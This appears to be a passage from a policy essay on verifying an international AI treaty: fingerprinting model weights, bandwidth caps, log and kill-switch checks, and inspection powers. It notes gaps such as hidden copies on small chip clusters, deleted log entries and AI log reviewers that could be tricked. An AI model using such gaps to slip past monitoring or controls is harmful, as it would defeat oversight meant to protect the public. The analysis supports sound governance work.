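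The draft by Scher and colleagues has no article on whether its duties continue in armed conflict. It is also harder to leave than the NPT. A state must give twelve months' notice instead of three and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Even after leaving, it could face "Protective Actions", which can include military strikes, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. States are more tempted to claim that an emergency has suspended a treaty when it is hard to leave lawfully, so such a draft needs the sentence on war even more than the NPT did.

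The NPT names no court or committee that can rule on what Articles I and II mean. Scher and colleagues' draft offers a faster process, giving a state accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An Executive Council can then order more monitoring or call for sanctions. But the council's first members are the United States and China, and it decides by consensus, so Washington could veto action on a complaint from a ministry it had cut off.

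The arrangement makes sense for a treaty meant mainly to reassure two rivals about each other, but for hosted models, user states would need seats too. Provider states are unlikely to let a panel order them to restore access, but they might let one decide whether a particular arrangement counts as a transfer. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues use as a model, also encourages its members to take disputes to the International Court of Justice.

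### What an inspector could check

An inspector could confirm that the weights are where the provider claims. The provider would register a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code computed from the whole file that changes if anyone alters a weight, and the inspector would recompute it at the declared site. Belfield describes a way to check a chip's location remotely by sending it a cryptographic challenge and timing the response, which takes longer to arrive if the chip has been moved far away.

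An inspector could also make it hard to copy the weights out by limiting the speed of the data centre's outside connection. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors apply a similar limit to the connections between chips and the rest of a data centre, mainly to distinguish running models from training new ones. An outside link of one megabyte a second could carry text answers to thousands of users at once, but copying out a model the size of GPT-3 would take about four days. Images and video would need a faster link, and the limit would not stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive.

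None of this rules out another copy. According to figures Scher and colleagues quote, the International Atomic Energy Agency relies on more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals, but such devices would not reveal a copied file.

The hidden copy might not need a building that would attract suspicion. Scher and colleagues would allow clusters of up to 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so GPT-3, at 350 gigabytes, would fit on five of them. Leading models today may be larger, but 16 chips could probably run quite a capable model for a single ministry.

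Logs are easier to check for accuracy than for completeness. An inspector could pick a recorded request, run it again on the same weights with the same settings, and compare the answers. Scher and colleagues' draft includes this method for checking declared computing work in general. To look for missing entries, the inspector could compare the work in the logs with the chips' power use. A large gap would be suspicious, but the comparison wouldn't reveal a few hundred deleted requests among millions.

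Reading the logs raises the ministry's privacy problem again. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests reviewing companies' code with an AI system that reads everything and tells inspectors only about possible violations. A similar system could read access logs. The paper warns that inspectors would have to make sure the review happened every time and that nobody could trick the system, which would be just as difficult with logs. The paper also lists limiting chips to approved models as a possible method, which would help show that a data centre abroad was running only the declared model.

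Keys are the easiest part to test. The inspector could ask the provider to cancel a test account and see whether the service stopped. At a foreign site, the inspector could disconnect the provider for longer than the licence lasts. If the model still responded, the user state would have control under the definition above. These tests would show only that the provider can stop the service, not that it would do so against its own government's wishes or keep the service running for a user state that had quarrelled with Washington.

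Inspectors could do even less about how the answers are used. The ministry can pass the proof code to its military the day it receives it, and the provider's records would not show this. A foreign laboratory could collect answers for distillation through dozens of ordinary-looking company accounts.

In discussing their own draft, Scher and colleagues concede that it is much easier to verify that nobody is making a new AI than that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. In 2025 they thought this tolerable, because it was not obvious that existing models could contribute much to building superintelligence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, published a year later, expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time such an agreement takes effect.

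Surprise inspections could deter some cheating. Scher and colleagues would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. The whole Executive Council would have to agree to each one, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own data centres. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to short-notice inspections that can't be refused, but no member has ever used it.
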